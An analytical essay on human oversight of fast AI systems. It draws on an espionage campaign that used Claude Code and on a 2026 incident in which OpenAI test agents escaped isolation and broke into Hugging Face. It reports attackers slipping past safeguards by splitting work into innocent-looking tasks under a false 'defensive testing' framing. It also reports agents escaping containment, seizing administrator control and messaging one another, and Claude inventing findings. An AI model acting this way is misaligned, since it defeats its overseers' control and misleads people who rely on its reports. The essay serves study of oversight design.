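An attack on computers can last much longer than its individual steps, which may be very fast. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002, and believes the Chinese state sponsored, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Even at two operations a second, judging each one separately would take 20 people if each judgement took 10 seconds, and more to avoid a queue.

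In a larger intrusion in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Their control program checked for new instructions every five seconds.

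In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or roughly one every six seconds. At 10 seconds each, one person reading without a break would need eight days to get through them.

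No one could have kept up with the individual messages, but stopping the intrusion didn't require reading them all, because a person can disconnect a system without doing so. Taking ten minutes to decide would have given the agents ten more minutes, about 1% of the 13 hours. OpenAI lost far more time by not noticing the intrusion. It ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alert that led to its discovery until 19 July, and staff didn't connect the alert to the intrusion until 20 July.

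### What to do when people are too slow

An organisation can approve a rule before the event, as engineers do when they set an airbag's threshold. The rule then acts at machine speed, but nobody judges the particular case, and the rule checks only what its writers thought to include. GTG-1002's operators split their attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and told Claude the work was defensive security testing. A rule that checked one task at a time could have allowed every step.

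An automatic hold stops any suspicious action until a person has reviewed it. Holds can save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of them bad, and a filter stops the bad one along with 1% of the others (invented figures). At 10 seconds each, a person can review the 101 held actions in about 17 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 28 hours.

The 100 good actions are delayed for no reason, and checking them takes up the reviewer's attention. Only one held action in 101 is bad, so the reviewer is likely to get used to approving, as Anthropic's testers did. If the filter misses the bad action, the reviewer never sees it. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had switched off many safeguards to measure what its models could do.

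A deliberate delay slows everyone down, whether or not anything looks wrong. In 2016 a new US stock exchange began delaying trading by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), using a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, explains that regulators allowed the delay in order to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. It is too short to help human judgement, since reading a 40-word request takes nearly 30,000 times as long.

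Delays can also cause trouble because the programs act on old information. Johnson shows half a second of trading in one company's shares, during which late price reports arrived in three bunches. A few milliseconds after each bunch, the price began to behave differently, and the last change was a sudden collapse. He suggests that programs relying on the late reports mistook each bunch for a burst of activity. This is one example, from before the exchange introduced its delay. Johnson mainly objects that nobody knew what such delays would do to the whole market.

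Trading halts give people time to respond. US exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. For large companies, the edges are normally at least 5% from the recent average price, so a 1% fall that lasts a second won't trigger a pause. People who need to buy or sell can't do so during a halt. An exchange can halt trading because all its trades pass through its own computers, but the victim of an intrusion can't halt the intruder's computers and may have to shut down its own.

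The last option is to let the event happen, review it afterwards and undo what can be undone. Some events partly undo themselves. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of mini flash crashes had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely within 100 trades. Even a full recovery didn't reverse the sales made at the bottom. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company could disable the stolen passwords and keys by replacing them, but it couldn't take back the four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded.

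Reviewing a fast event can take longer than the event itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Reading them at 10 seconds each would take about 47 hours. The company used language models to analyse the record, and its first warning had also come from an AI-assisted system. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

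### Can human approval keep pace with AI systems?

Anthropic has made much of the case that people can't keep up with machines. The company says human hackers could not have matched the speed of GTG-1002's attack, and it advises security teams to try using AI to detect and respond to threats. It has also replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check, citing the testers who approved dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the AI in both cases, so it benefits if others accept the argument. Hugging Face, which had no such product to promote, described using language models to make sense of the attack on its systems.

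Other researchers keep a person in charge of consequential actions and try to improve what that person sees. Hossain and colleagues did this with their linked evidence, though people still needed about half a minute for each decision. OpenAI now requires restrictions, monitoring and review before it turns its models back on for a particular kind of work. Turning a model back on can wait, so a slow review only delays it.

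GTG-1002 relied on human operators to decide when to move from exploring a target to attacking it, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter account, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In its examples, people spent 2 to 10 minutes approving an attack after the AI had worked for one to four hours, and 5 to 20 minutes approving a data theft that took the AI two to six hours. If each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, one campaign needed between 8 minutes and 2 hours of human judgement. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so these times are probably estimates.

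The campaign therefore supports both sides. People could not have approved several operations a second, but they could approve a few important steps. The two sides mostly disagree about which actions need a person's approval, which reaction time doesn't settle.

Reaction time sets a limit only above about five requests a second, but a person who has to read 40 words for each request can handle only one every 10 seconds. Between those rates, a person can answer every request but doesn't have time to read each one. People therefore become too slow to review requests at a rate fifty times lower than the rate at which they become too slow to answer them. Faster reactions would barely help, since cutting 100 ms from a ten-minute review would shorten it by less than 0.02%.

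Requiring human approval for only a few important steps has its own weakness, because the approver may not understand what they are approving. An average adult can read roughly 500 to 2,400 words in 2 to 10 minutes, so GTG-1002's operators can't have checked hours of the AI's work for themselves in that time. They relied on its reports when approving steps, and Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully. An approver who depends on an AI system's summary can approve something the summary describes wrongly, however long they take.

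OpenAI's staff had ample time to stop the agents before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents first reached the internet in the July tests, a monitoring tool warned of unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using an internal software server to pass messages, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of that server, and they took it offline the same day. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online through another flaw in the same software. OpenAI says that its incident leaders had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.
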